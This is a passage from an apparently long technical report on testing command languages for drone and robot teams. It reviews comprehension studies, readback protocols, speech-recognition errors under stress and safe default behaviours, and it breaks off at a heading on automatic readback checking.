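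Participants gave a true-or-false answer 93% of the time, taking 21 seconds on average, and 85% of those answers were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If "don't know" and missing answers count as failures, the success rate is about 79% (0.93 × 0.85).

The errors clustered in a few sentences. Many participants rejected a true sentence with "or", perhaps because "and" would have described the picture better. They also had trouble with an if-sentence whose condition was false, and with "nothing but", which they took to imply "at least one". A coordinator who made this last mistake would reject the sentence about D3 above. After telling a drone to photograph nothing but hikers, the coordinator might also expect at least one photograph, although a drone that took none would have obeyed.

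Kuhn notes that 92% of the answers were correct without four of these sentences, which he regards as special cases. That figure is useful for judging the rest of the language, but a team deciding whether to release a command language should use the lower figure unless it removes the troublesome constructions.

### Comparing ACE with formal notations

Diagrams also allow a fair comparison between languages, since the same diagram can be used to test both. In a later experiment, summarised by Kuhn and Bergel, Kuhn compared ACE with another notation, which *A Brief State of the Art for Ontology Authoring* (2014) identifies as a simplified version of Manchester OWL, a formal language for describing concepts and how they relate. The 64 participants were students or graduates without higher education in computer science or logic. They understood ACE better, learned it faster and preferred it. Even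 under a strict time limit, they judged more than 90% of the ACE statements correctly.

Kuhn and Bergel used the same method to compare ACE with two formal notations, SOUL and Prolog, for documenting software. The diagrams showed software components and how they used, monitored or notified one another. One ACE statement was "Every component that uses a legacy-component is a core-component". In SOUL, a statement of this kind looked like this:

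`'x isCoreComponent if 'x isComponent, 'y isLegacyComponent, 'x uses: 'y`

The experiment had 20 participants, all graduates or advanced undergraduates in software engineering, and went as follows:

1. Participants had up to ten minutes to study a short explanation of the first language and a diagram with five true and five false statements.
2. They had up to six minutes to judge ten new statements about another diagram.
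3. They repeated both steps for the other two languages. The test diagrams had the same structure but different names and positions, so none was harder than the others.
4. They filled in a questionnaire about their background and preferences.

Kuhn and Bergel balanced the order of the languages across participants, so practice didn't favour any of them. "Don't know" and missing answers counted as half a point, which is what guessing would earn on average.

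| | ACE | Prolog | SOUL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 10 | 9.0 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Average time for learning and test | 9 minutes | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Would choose it for documentation | 65% | 15% | 20% |

The differences between ACE and the other two were highly significant for both score and time. Familiarity doesn't explain them, since 55% of the participants had used a language like Prolog and only 30% one like ACE. But ten minutes is very little time to learn Prolog, so the results apply more to beginners than to experts. In both experiments, people also judged descriptions, not orders. On average, one in ten answers about ACE was wrong, which may be tolerable in a description of software but not in an order to an aircraft.

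To use the method for commands, designers would have to show behaviour over time. Participants could watch a short animation of two drones on a map and decide whether Drone 2 had obeyed the order. Half the animations should show it disobeying, because Siu and colleagues found that people lean towards accepting a specification. If 80% of the flights were correct, someone who always answered "yes" would score 80%. Testers should also report scores for correct and incorrect flights separately, because missing disobedience puts a coordinator in more danger than raising a false alarm.

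### How people misread if-then rules

Operators often need to tell a machine in advance what to do when something happens. Millions of people already write commands like this for their homes and online accounts, using services such as IFTTT ("if this then that"), which pairs a trigger with an action.

Huang and Cakmak, in *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, studied a weakness of these rules. The word "if" can introduce either an event, which happens at a moment, such as a doorbell ringing, or a state, which lasts for a time, such as rain. Some actions, such as sending an email, are over at once, while others, such as switching on a light, last until something reverses them.

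In the first study, 60 people recruited online read rules and said when the action would start. They mostly agreed about events, with 76% of answers saying "immediately". But they disagreed about states, and their answers depended on which state the rule mentioned:

| Rule | Exactly when the state begins | Up to 10 minutes later | At any point during the state | Never, or another answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
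| "If it is between 3:00 and 4:00 pm" | 4 | 8 | 46 | 2 |
| "If it is raining" | 18 | 36 | 6 | 0 |

According to the paper's text, 36.7% of the answers about states were "exactly when the state begins", but these counts give 22 out of 120, or 18%. Either way, most people didn't give the answer Huang and Cakmak had expected, that the action starts as soon as the state does.

People also disagreed about when a lasting action ends. When the trigger was an event, 56% of answers said the lights would stay on, compared with 33% when it was a state. Most participants apparently expected lights triggered by a state to go off by themselves when the rain stopped or the hour was over. In an IFTTT-style system, they would stay on until another rule turned them off.

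The second study was mainly a production test, in which 42 other people wrote rules for a simulated smart home. Huang and Cakmak asked them to keep the heating off unless the outside temperature was below 40 °F. Thirty-three wrote only a rule to turn the heating on, and six also wrote one to turn it off. In another task, the home had to send an email whenever the user got to work by 9:00 am. Half the participants combined "I arrive at work" with "it turns 9:00 am". Both are events, so the email would go out only if the user arrived at exactly 9:00, not earlier.

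The confusion remained after participants had written rules. They then read a rule that set the thermostat to 75 °F if it was snowing. Twenty-seven expected the thermostat to stay at 75 °F after the snow stopped, and 15 expected it to turn off.

These people had no training, and nine out of ten in the first study had never heard of IFTTT. The results show what people assume before anyone explains the rules, and trained operators may do better. But a drone coordinator could easily make the same assumptions. Given the order "If the wind is above 30 knots, stay below 50 metres," one coordinator may expect the drone to climb again when the wind drops, and another may expect it to stay low. Whoever is wrong might send a second aircraft to a height that the first drone is already using.

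Huang and Cakmak suggest using different words for the two kinds of trigger, such as "when" for events and "while" for states. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Zancanaro et al. (2022) found in an observational study that "when" and "while" helped people distinguish events from states. But *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* reports that although people tended to prefer such words, "when" may be no better than "if" at helping them tell the two apart. Designers who adopt these words should therefore test them as they would any others. Zancanaro et al. also found some evidence that people got better at spotting faulty rules when they had an explicit description of how the system evaluates and activates rules. Designers could include such a description in operators' training.

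### Pass marks for symbols

The best-known existing pass marks are in standards for safety signs. These signs are a reasonable comparison because, like commands, they have fixed meanings and call for action. ISO 9186 gives a method for testing them but no pass mark. According to ISO, the bodies that adopt a symbol can decide what score it needs. *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees* (Gungor, 2023) gives pass marks of 67% correct in ISO 3864, a standard for safety signs, and 85% in ANSI Z535.3, its American counterpart.

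The *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* (1991), written for a redesign of the American symbols, quotes a second condition from the draft standard of the time. Besides 85% correct answers, a symbol should have no more than 5% critical confusions. According to the protocol, some symbols, such as those for lasers and biohazards, are very unlikely to reach this level with the general public.

Many symbols in use do not meet the 67% and 85% comprehension thresholds. Gungor tested 22 standard signs on 139 workers at a Turkish factory, most of whom had received training on safety signs. Thirteen signs reached 67% and only five reached 85%, even though guessing among the four multiple-choice options would have given 25%.

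Two of the worst results show why critical confusions need a separate count. Only 22.5% of the workers chose "toxic material" for the skull and crossbones, but 73% chose "danger of death", which would still make them keep away. Slightly more workers, 27.4%, correctly identified the sign for a defibrillator, a device that can restart a heart. But 41% thought it warned that high voltage could stop their heart, so they might avoid the device when someone needed it.

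Even the stricter American mark is too lax for commands because it allows a critical confusion in one answer out of 20. At that rate, a coordinator who gave 40 such orders during a search would misunderstand two of them on average. Signs are also usually backed by other protection, and ISO warns that a sign isn't an easy alternative to physical barriers, education or surveillance. A drone, however, may act on an order within seconds. The marks for signs also have to be achievable by members of the public who have never seen the symbol, whereas an employer can train operators and keep those who fail the test away from the controls.

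A symbol test usually measures what share of people understand a sign when they first see it. But designers of a command need to know how often operators will misunderstand it in use, which also depends on how often they give it.

A service can set the pass mark from how often it gives an order and how many critical confusions it will accept. Suppose a rescue service gives the "hold" order 200 times a year and will accept one critical confusion every five years, or one in 1,000 orders. It might accept a higher rate if other safeguards would catch most of the errors, but it would also need evidence that those safeguards work.

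### How many trials a test needs

A comprehension test with no critical errors, like a listening test with no confusions, can't rule out rare ones, but it does put a limit on how common they are. Suppose the true error rate is *p* and the test has *n* independent trials, meaning that the result of one doesn't help to predict another. The chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

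(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Testers call this the rule of three. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an error.

A single error raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the team would need roughly 4,700 trials to make the same claim. The team should fix the number of trials in advance, because if it keeps testing until the results look good, it will eventually pass some bad commands by luck. Good commands can also fail the test. If a command's true error rate is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the permitted rate, a test of 3,000 trials will still produce at least one error about a quarter of the time.

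These calculations assume independent trials, but one person's answers usually aren't independent. A coordinator who presses the wrong key may never do it again, while one who believes that "hold" means "hover over one spot" will make the same error every time. The within-person correlation, ρ, measures this dependence. When ρ is 0, an operator's earlier errors don't help predict later ones, and when it is 1, each operator makes the error either every time or never.

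If each operator does *m* trials, testers can estimate the equivalent number of independent trials by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results from the same operator. Suppose 20 operators do 150 trials each and ρ is 0.05. The divisor is 1 + 149 × 0.05, or 8.45, so the 3,000 trials are equivalent to only about 355 independent ones. If all 3,000 are clean, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/355, or about 0.8%, rather than the 0.1% that the team might have claimed from 3/3,000.

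More operators help much more than more trials per operator. These figures also assume that ρ is 0.05 and that nobody makes a critical error:

| Operators | Trials each | Total trials | Worth in independent trials | Upper limit on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 150 | 3,000 | 355 | 1 in 118 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 393 | 1 in 131 |
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 1,224 | 1 in 408 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 2,069 | 1 in 690 |
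| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A test with 20 operators is equivalent to at most 400 independent trials (20/0.05), however long it runs. At the 21 seconds per sentence in Kuhn's first experiment, 3,000 answers would take 17.5 hours in total, but finding and training hundreds of suitable operators would take far longer.

Testers can't calculate ρ for critical errors from a clean test, since there are no errors to compare. They could estimate it from harmless errors, which are more common, but this may be too optimistic if the critical ones come from fixed beliefs. If ρ were 1, the 3,000 trials would be worth just 20, one for each operator, and the limit would be about 14%. (The exact formula is better than 3/*n* for such small numbers.)

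A claim about one command also has to be based on trials of that command. If the team spreads 3,000 independent trials evenly over 30 commands, each gets 100, and the limit for each command is about 3%.

A small test can find common misunderstandings. If one coordinator in ten believes that "hold" means "hover over one spot", a test with 20 randomly chosen coordinators has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. The designers can then rename the command or change the training before they pay for a larger test.

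## What time pressure does to commands

The comprehension tests described so far gave people a fair amount of time. Kuhn's participants, for instance, had five minutes per diagram, while a coordinator who sees two drones converging may have a few seconds. Haste can affect how people read and give commands.

### Three wordings of one idea

Zaroukian ran two experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory on a controlled natural language called ITA Controlled English. Participants saw a diagram like Kuhn's, showing which of three people read which of three books, and decided whether it was consistent with a rule. One rule meant that anyone who reads a book reads no other. Each rule had to express that two things were different, and Zaroukian compared three wordings for this: "is not", "cannot be" and "is different to".

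In the first experiment, 75 people recruited online worked through seven practice items with explanations, then 24 test items with no time limit. Sixteen of the test items contained one of the three wordings. Participants answered correctly about 75% of the time and took 12.8 seconds on average. The wordings made no detectable difference to accuracy (p = 0.695) or speed (p = 0.654).

The second experiment added a limit of 15 seconds per item and counted late answers as wrong. Of 199 new participants, Zaroukian analysed the 132 who scored above 50%, the level expected from guessing. They averaged 71%, and accuracy now differed between the wordings (p = 0.039). People understood "is not" more accurately than "cannot be" (p = 0.032). Zaroukian suggests that "cannot" often signals an inference, as in "John can't be home, because I just saw him at the store", so readers may have looked for a context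 that wasn't there.

This is weak evidence that time pressure makes wording matter. If the wordings were equally clear, a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time. The second analysis also included more people, so it could detect smaller differences whether or not the deadline affected them. To show that the deadline was responsible, Zaroukian would have had to test whether the gap between wordings was larger with it than without it.

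The exclusion cut-off is another problem, because about 40% of people who guessed on all 16 items would score above 50% and be kept. It also removes people who understood the task but couldn't do it in 15 seconds, whose results matter most in a test of time pressure.

Including the excluded participants suggests that the time limit affected scores much more than the wording did. In a pilot of the timed experiment, 77 people averaged 54%. In the main experiment, the 67 excluded participants scored 50% at most, so the average for all 199 was at most about 64%. Without a time limit, the average was 75%. People weren't randomly assigned to the timed and untimed groups, but both groups came from the same website and did the same task.

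The participants were all online workers reading abstract rules, and none had to give an order. Zaroukian's poster on the study lists more naturalistic settings and other time limits as next steps. For a drone team, the lesson is to compare candidate wordings with and without a deadline, because an untimed test may miss differences that matter in use.

### What a hurried sender leaves out

A coordinator in a hurry might shorten "Drone three, return to base" to "Return to base", which may seem just as clear to someone who has been watching Drone 3 for the past minute. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi et al., 2026) includes this error in its test of a voice interface, dropping the addressee with a probability of 15% to imitate an overloaded operator. That figure is an assumption, since a program generated the commands and a speech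 synthesiser spoke them. A rescue service could replace it with a count from its own exercises.

Leaving out part of a command becomes more dangerous when the software fills in the missing part. Suppose an order with no addressee goes to whichever drone the coordinator addressed last. That is usually the right drone, so coordinators come to rely on the software's choice. Then Drone 3 gets into trouble just after the coordinator has spoken to Drone 2. The coordinator says "return to base", and the software recalls Drone 2. It gives no warning because the completed order is valid.

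Designers can also reduce how much the sender has to compose. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues use the term "intention-to-action gap" for the error-prone step of turning a rescue goal into low-level commands. Their interface uses a language model to plan from spoken or drawn instructions. In a simulated search, it cut completion time by about 64% and reported workload by 43% compared with a command-based interface. But the success rate rose by only 7%, and finishing sooner doesn't show that the swarm interpreted each instruction as the operator meant it.

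### Why senders think they have been clear

Haste also makes people worse at allowing for what others don't know. In *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, Epley, Keysar and colleagues had 96 students read stories about a man called Tom and listen to messages he left on an answering machine. Tom was either sincere or sarcastic, depending on the version of the story. The students had to predict whether a listener who didn't know the story would hear sarcasm. Half had three seconds to answer, and the researchers told the other half to take their time.

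| | Expected the listener to hear sarcasm when Tom was sarcastic | Expected it when Tom was sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried students | 66% | 28% |
| Unhurried students | 50% | 45% |

The listener would hear the same message in both cases, so the story should have made no difference to the predictions. The predictions differed by 38 percentage points among hurried students and by a statistically insignificant 5 points among the others. All the hurried students met the deadline, taking about a second on average, so feeling rushed may be enough to cause the error. But the unhurried students were told to think carefully, so the experiment may overstate the difference between haste and a normal pace.

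Speakers overrate their clarity even without a deadline. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Keysar and Henly asked people to say ambiguous sentences, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", to convey one particular meaning. That sentence has the same attachment problem as "photograph the hiker with the spotlight". Schonwlad's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information* reports that 40 pairs took part and that listeners misunderstood 39% of the time, even though the speakers knew the sentences were ambiguous. Listeners were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

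Schonwlad also reports that speakers were wrong in 46% of the cases where they thought they had been understood. This seems inconsistent with the overall misunderstanding rate of 39%, because it would mean that speakers were understood more often when they doubted it. More likely, 46% is the share of misunderstood sentences that speakers thought were understood, and the accompanying figure of 12% is the share of understood sentences that they thought were misunderstood. If so, speakers thought they were understood about 72% of the time (0.46 × 39% + 0.88 × 61%) but were actually understood 61% of the time. Language Log's *Illusions of understanding* quotes a later experiment with a larger gap, in which Chinese speakers thought listeners had understood them 70% of the time, an overestimate of 26 percentage points.

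According to the Chicago Maroon, Keysar and Henly acknowledged that their speakers read sentences aloud instead of making up their own. This limitation matters less for a command language, whose users also speak phrases that somebody else wrote. A greater difference is that the study's listeners were people, and a coordinator may make more or less allowance for a machine.

In a second experiment, overhearers who knew the intended meaning listened to recordings of the speakers and did not systematically overestimate how well the speakers had conveyed it. Another coordinator who knows the plan and listens in might therefore notice an unclear order that the sender believes is clear.

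### How stress and noise affect speech recognition

People under stress tend to speak faster, louder and at a higher pitch, but developers have trained most speech recognisers on calm voices. The usual measure of a recogniser's performance is its word error rate, which is the number of words it replaces, drops or inserts, divided by the number spoken. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) puts the best recogniser's rate at about 2% for speech read aloud and 5% to 12% for spontaneous speech.

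Speech recognisers make many more errors on recordings from emergency work. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports a word error rate of 32% on a 484-word transcript of body-worn camera audio. In *EgoEMS* (2025), the best of four recognisers had a rate of 31% on ten samples of emergency medical crews talking. Both samples are small, and they mix stress with noise and overlapping speech.

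Other researchers have changed one condition at a time. In *BERSting at the Screams*, Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) had 98 actors speak and shout nonsense phrases at home, acting seven emotions, with a smartphone at various distances. In *PAREDA*, Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026) either sped up recordings of people discussing research papers or added white noise to the recordings.

| Change | Recogniser | Word error rate before | After |
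|---|---|---|---|
| Shouting | Whisper turbo | 23% | 37% |
| Fearful instead of neutral voice | Whisper turbo | 22% | 34% |
| Phone outside the room instead of near the body | Whisper turbo | 22% | 45% |
| Recording played 1.5 times faster | CrisperWhisper | 5% | 26% |
| White noise | CrisperWhisper | 5% | 11% |

The last two rows come from one Australian speaker. A sped-up recording differs slightly from hurried speech, since people in a hurry also slur and skip sounds. Nonsense phrases are harder to recognise than commands because the recogniser can't use context to predict the next word. The percentages therefore won't apply to a drone interface. But shouting, fear and speed all made recognition worse, and an emergency can involve all three at once.

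Ameri and colleagues measured accuracy on whole commands instead of single words. Their software identified both the action and the addressee correctly for 70% of commands in clean audio and 63% in noise. Without the rules they had added to correct sound-alikes such as "drone too", the figures were 51% and 42%. None of the synthetic speakers was under stress, so the software might do worse with real operators.

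Results also depend on the recogniser. *Pilot Speech Performance While Talking to a Speech Recognizer* (1985) describes two early tests with equipment from the same maker. Stress from the pilots' flying task severely degraded the performance of an isolated-word recogniser but had no significant effect on a connected-word one. A team therefore has to test the recogniser it intends to use, and repeat the test when the supplier changes the recogniser.

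### Caddian's shorter emergency signals

Caddian's developers shortened some of its messages after divers asked for quick, easy signals for states such as dizziness, hypoxia (too little oxygen) and nitrogen narcosis (a state similar to drunkenness, caused by breathing nitrogen at depth). In the earlier version, "I am out of breath" took five gestures: start, problem, be out of, breath, end. Chiarella's revision replaced the middle three with a single gesture. It also cut the message for an ear problem from five gestures to three and the one for general danger from four to three.

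Shortening a command from five gestures to three gives the diver less to remember and the robot less to recognise. If the robot reads each gesture correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it reads all five gestures correctly 77% of the time and all three correctly 86% of the time.

But a shorter message also has less redundancy, meaning fewer parts that help the receiver detect or repair mistakes in the others. In the old version, the "problem" gesture could alert the robot even if it misread what followed, and many misreadings would have broken the grammar. In the new version, "out of breath" is a single gesture between the start and end signs, and more than a dozen other gestures can take its place, including "boat". If the robot misreads "out of breath" as "boat", it has a valid order to go to the boat and may leave behind a diver who can't breathe. Caddian's thumbs-up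 check could catch this mistake if the diver can still read the screen.

Designers can recover some of the lost protection without making the message longer. They can reserve the most distinctive gestures for emergencies and give the robot the same initial response to every emergency signal, perhaps staying with the diver and alerting the surface. Mistaking "out of breath" for "cramp" would then do little harm in the first few seconds. The remaining danger would be mistaking an emergency signal for a routine one, so designers should check a confusion matrix for that error first.

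### Testing under pressure

A test under pressure can use the same questions and scoring as an untimed one. For the two drones over the river, it could go as follows:

1. Calculate the deadline from the job. If the drones are 400 metres apart and each flies towards the other at 10 metres per second, they will meet in 20 seconds. If the software takes 3 seconds to process an order and a drone takes 5 to stop, the coordinator has 12 seconds to notice the danger and finish speaking.
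2. Train the participants and send away anyone who fails an untimed check. After that, keep everyone in the analysis, however badly they do under pressure.
3. Have each participant try every candidate wording with no limit, with 12 seconds and with 6 seconds, in varying order. The team can then test whether haste changes the difference between wordings.
4. Add a second task, such as answering radio calls from searchers on foot. Score this task too, because some participants will protect their drone commands by ignoring the radio.
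5. Play recorded wind and rotor noise while participants are speaking. Noise mixed in afterwards would miss the way people change their voices to be heard.
6. Mix emergencies with routine orders without warning. Give each participant only a few, since someone who has an emergency every five minutes will be waiting for the next one, and recruit more participants to make up the numbers.

Products should be compared in realistic noise, because noise can change which one is more accurate. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026), Gemini was 2.0 percentage points more accurate than a rival system at judging the sentiment of clean speech, but 5.6 points less accurate when background voices were as loud as the speaker. Tests should also use a realistic radio link. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a testbed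 that imitates emergency radio systems. People transcribed speech better than every recogniser setup tested, especially when long bursts of errors corrupted the signal. A radio channel on which human colleagues understand one another may therefore be too poor for a drone to understand commands.

Testers should record late answers separately from wrong ones. A coordinator who answers late may need a shorter command, while one who answers wrongly may need a different word or more training. When participants give the orders, testers should count missing fields and wrong addressees, and ask after each order whether the participant thinks the drone understood it. If participants think the drone understood 90% of their orders but it understood only 75%, designers can't rely on them to notice when an order needs repeating.

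### Safe defaults and a stop command

Some orders will still arrive incomplete, and the software can handle them safely only if it detects that something is missing. At present, it would accept the "hold" order without its "until" clause. If the grammar required every "hold" to end with either "until" and a condition or "until recalled", the software would recognise an order without that ending as unfinished.

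No single default suits every unfinished order. If Drone 2 receives "Drone 2, cross…", it should carry on as before, because half an order is no reason to enter new airspace. If it receives "Drone 2, hold…", carrying on might take it straight towards Drone 1. Designers can therefore distinguish verbs that restrict a drone from verbs that send it somewhere new:

| What arrives | What the software does |
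|---|---|
| "Drone 2, hold…" | Drone 2 hovers, and the software asks where and until when |
| "Drone 2, cross…" | Drone 2 continues its current task, and the software asks where to cross |
| "Return to base" | No drone changes course, and the software asks which one should return |
| "Stop" | Every drone stops |

Ameri and colleagues use a similar rule for addressees. If no drone fits the order, their software alerts the operator, and if several fit, it starts a procedure to find out which one the operator meant. Collision avoidance and the low-battery rule have to stay active during a default such as hovering, because a hovering drone may still be in another's path or run down its battery.

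The stop command should need no addressee, number or closing phrase, and it should work whatever the machine is doing. Caddian's short form of "stop" does not meet this requirement because it uses the same gestures as the answer "no". Leaving out numbers also makes the command easier to recognise. In *Scenario-Based Programming of Voice-Controlled Medical Robotic Systems*, a recogniser identified every simple command correctly when the operator kept to the vocabulary, but it sometimes confused "eight" with "eighty" and "seventeen" with "seventy".

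A critical command should sound unlike everything else in the vocabulary. One of the errors Ameri and colleagues simulate is "report" turning into "abort", and they require confirmation for critical commands such as "abort" even when the software's confidence is high. But if confirmation takes four seconds, a drone flying at 10 metres per second travels another 40 metres. Designers can avoid the delay by providing two commands. "Stop" would make the drones hover immediately, which the coordinator can easily reverse, while "abort mission" would require confirmation. Fixed-wing aircraft can't hover, so they would need another definition of "stop", such as circling at a safe height.

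A button gives the coordinator a second way to stop the drones when noise drowns out speech. Testers should check both the button and the spoken command, and count how often the drones stop when nobody has ordered it. "Stop" is a common word in conversation, and if remarks like "Stop worrying, Two is fine" halt a search several times a day, coordinators may look for a way to switch the command off.

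## Readback and confirmation

Safe defaults help when the software can tell that an order is incomplete. But an order can also arrive complete and wrong, and then a person has to notice. Readback, in which the receiver repeats a command so that the sender can check it, gives the sender a chance to do so. It works as a loop:

1. The coordinator sends the order, "Drone 2, hold north of the river until Drone 1 passes."
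2. Drone 2's software repeats what it received.
3. The coordinator compares the reply with the order.
4. If they differ, the coordinator corrects the drone, which repeats the new version.

Even when a repetition exposes a misunderstanding, the speaker can fail to notice it. The pilot in southeast Asia who fatally descended to 400 feet had first read that altitude back, so the controller could have caught the mistake. Aviation researchers call a wrong repetition a readback error and the controller's failure to catch it a hearback error.

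### Echo, restatement and preview

Which mistakes the coordinator can notice depends on what the drone sends back. An echo repeats the words of the order. A restatement gives the command as the software has interpreted it, and a preview shows what the drone is about to do. Suppose the software still defines "passes" as "reaches the north bank":

| Reply | What the coordinator gets | Failures it can expose |
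|---|---|---|
| Echo | "Hold north of the river until Drone 1 passes" | Misheard or missing words |
| Restatement | "Staying anywhere north of the river until Drone 1 reaches the north bank" | The same, plus wrong parsing and unexpected definitions |
| Preview | A map on which Drone 2 heads south while Drone 1 is still coming north | The same, plus orders whose wording doesn't serve the coordinator's purpose |

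An echo would not have helped the coast guard captain at Haneda, who heard "number one" correctly but misunderstood what it meant. Caddian's text display is close to an echo, and a diver could easily overlook a missing number marker in it. The diver would be much more likely to notice the error from an outline of the 24-metre square that the robot was about to survey because of the missing marker.

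Previews are also limited because they come before the flight, so they can't show that wind will later push the drone off course. A map also usually shows only one possible future. Strong and weak until differ only if Drone 1 never arrives, so a preview of a normal crossing would look the same under both. The designers could add a line about Drone 1 never arriving, but that would make the message longer.

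### Searching a conversation for errors

Zhao and Rozier's model of air traffic control assumed that nobody mishears anything. Bolton (2015), in *Model Checking Human–Human Communication Protocols Using Task Models and Miscommunication Generation*, drops that assumption and checks whether a readback procedure still works when people make mistakes. The example has an air traffic controller who wants an aircraft to turn to a new heading, a pilot flying, who operates the controls, and a pilot monitoring, who handles the radio. The method has five steps:

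1. The analyst writes the conversation as a task that all three people share. The task is a tree, in which large activities such as "communicate the heading" divide into single actions such as pressing the radio switch. Conditions determine when an activity starts, repeats and ends.
2. A program translates the tree into a model that a computer can search. It gives every transmission a normal version, in which everyone receives the right heading, and a faulty one, in which the speaker may say any heading and each listener may hear any heading. To keep the model small, Bolton uses only one correct heading and three incorrect ones, enough for all three people to be wrong in different ways.
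3. The analyst sets the maximum number of faulty transmissions. A transmission counts as one error even if both pilots mishear it.
4. The analyst states the property that the conversation should guarantee.
5. A model checker searches every possible run for one that violates the property.

In words, the property is that whenever the crew has finished changing the heading, the heading in the cockpit display is the one the controller intended. In the temporal logic introduced earlier, with shorter names than Bolton's, it is:

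G(done → displayed = intended)

A crew that never finished would satisfy this formula, because "done" would never be true. Bolton therefore also checks F done, which means the crew eventually finishes, and confirms that the model can't get stuck.

### Three protocols

Bolton tested three procedures, each designed to fix the fault found in the one before. Bolton and Bass (2013) had already analysed Protocol 1 in *Evaluating Human-Human Communication Protocols with Miscommunication Generation and Model Checking*.

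| | How the crew confirms the heading | Errors it withstands | Errors that can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol 1 | The pilot monitoring reads back the heading. The pilot flying then dials it in, and the pilot monitoring reads the display aloud. | 0 | 1 |
| Protocol 2 | The pilot flying dials in the heading first. If the display matches what the pilot monitoring heard, that pilot reads it back. If not, the pilots ask the controller to repeat the order. | 1 | 2 |
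| Protocol 3 | The pilots settle any disagreement themselves and read back the display. The controller then repeats the heading once more. | 2 | 3 |

Protocol 1 appears to check everything twice, but the model checker found a way for a single error to defeat it. Here is that run, with made-up headings in place of Bolton's abstract ones:

1. The controller says "heading 070". The pilot monitoring hears 070, but the pilot flying hears 010.
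2. The pilot monitoring reads back 070. The controller hears the right heading and is satisfied.
3. The pilot flying dials in 010.
4. The pilot monitoring points at the display and reads out "010".
5. This matches what the pilot flying heard from the controller, so the pilot flying engages 010.

The controller checked one pilot's understanding while the other pilot was setting the heading. Protocol 2 removes this fault by having the crew read back the heading in the display, which the aircraft will follow. It fails if both pilots mishear 070 as 010 and the controller then mishears their "010" as 070. Protocol 3 fails if the pilots also mishear the controller's final repetition as 010.

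A drone interface can have the same fault as Protocol 1. If the coordinator's tablet produces the readback from its own copy of the order, and the radio link corrupts the copy sent to the drone, the coordinator will approve an order that the drone never received. The readback should come from the copy that the drone will execute.

### What the model leaves out

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of errors allowed. Bolton's fitted curves imply that each extra error allowed multiplies the number of states by about five to eight, depending on the protocol. Checking the heading property took less than three seconds in every case, but a mission with dozens of orders could be too large to search.

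The model also has no probabilities, so the result doesn't show how often Protocol 2 fails. It treats hearing 070 as 010 and hearing it as 345 as equally possible, although people are more likely to confuse numbers that sound alike. If 1% of transmissions went wrong independently, two errors would coincide once in 10,000 exchanges. But a controller who has just said "070" expects to hear it back, so the errors probably aren't independent. If the controller missed half of the wrong readbacks, the figure would be one in 200.

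Finally, everyone in the model follows the protocol exactly. Real pilots forget steps, so the result is too optimistic. But they also do more than the procedure requires. A pilot who had just read back 070 and then saw 010 on the display would probably object, which would end the run in which Protocol 1 fails. Bolton leaves lapses of memory and attention, and messages that never arrive, for future work.

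### How often readbacks go wrong

Recordings of real radio traffic can supply some of the missing probabilities. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) analyses 51 hours of traffic from five US control centres, recorded between March and August 2006, and compares 3,799 full or partial readbacks with the controllers' messages.

Only 29% of readbacks were correct and complete, but most faults were harmless. In 67% of readbacks, the pilot only left something out, nearly always a word such as "point" in a radio frequency. A further 4.0% (151 readbacks) contained a wrong or transposed item, such as "two four zero" for "two three zero". Prinzo and colleagues use the term "readback error" only for these.

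They measured a message's length by its number of topics, such as altitude or speed, and its complexity by the number of separate items the pilot had to remember. An instruction to contact Minneapolis Center on 118.8 has one topic but a complexity of 6, since almost every digit counts as a separate item. Longer messages led to more omissions and more readback errors. More complex messages also led to more omissions, but their effect on readback errors wasn't statistically significant.

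That contrast is weaker than it sounds because it comes from averages for groups of messages. When Prinzo and colleagues compared individual messages, readback errors had a small but significant correlation with complexity (0.11) as well as with length (0.14). Long messages were also rare, as only about 1.5% of all messages had three or more topics. Prinzo and colleagues recommend that controllers include no more than three topics in a message and give route clearances separately. For a drone team, the safest reading is that a coordinator should give each instruction in a separate order.

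Pilots made errors when repeating 2.6% of altitudes but 5.8% of altitude restrictions, such as instructions to cross a certain point at a certain height. Like these restrictions, an order with an "until" clause ties an action to a condition.

Later figures for readback errors are similar, though researchers count them in different ways. Slides from SESAR, the European research programme on air traffic management, report 87 errors in about 2,000 exchanges, or 4.4%. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) cites studies that found errors in between one in 100 and one in 16 communications.

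Estimates of how many errors controllers miss vary much more. *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* (Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues) cites studies in which controllers caught 90% of readback errors when aircraft were en route, 63% in control towers and 50% when aircraft were approaching an airport. *Lessons Learned from the Speech Recognition and Understanding project HAAWAII* (Jameel and Helmke, 2023) puts the share missed at 40% to 60%. If 4% of readbacks are wrong and controllers miss between 10% and 50% of those, between 4 and 20 errors in every 1,000 readbacks go uncorrected. Human readback catches many errors, but a rescue service shouldn't assume that it catches nearly all of them.

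### Automatic readback checking

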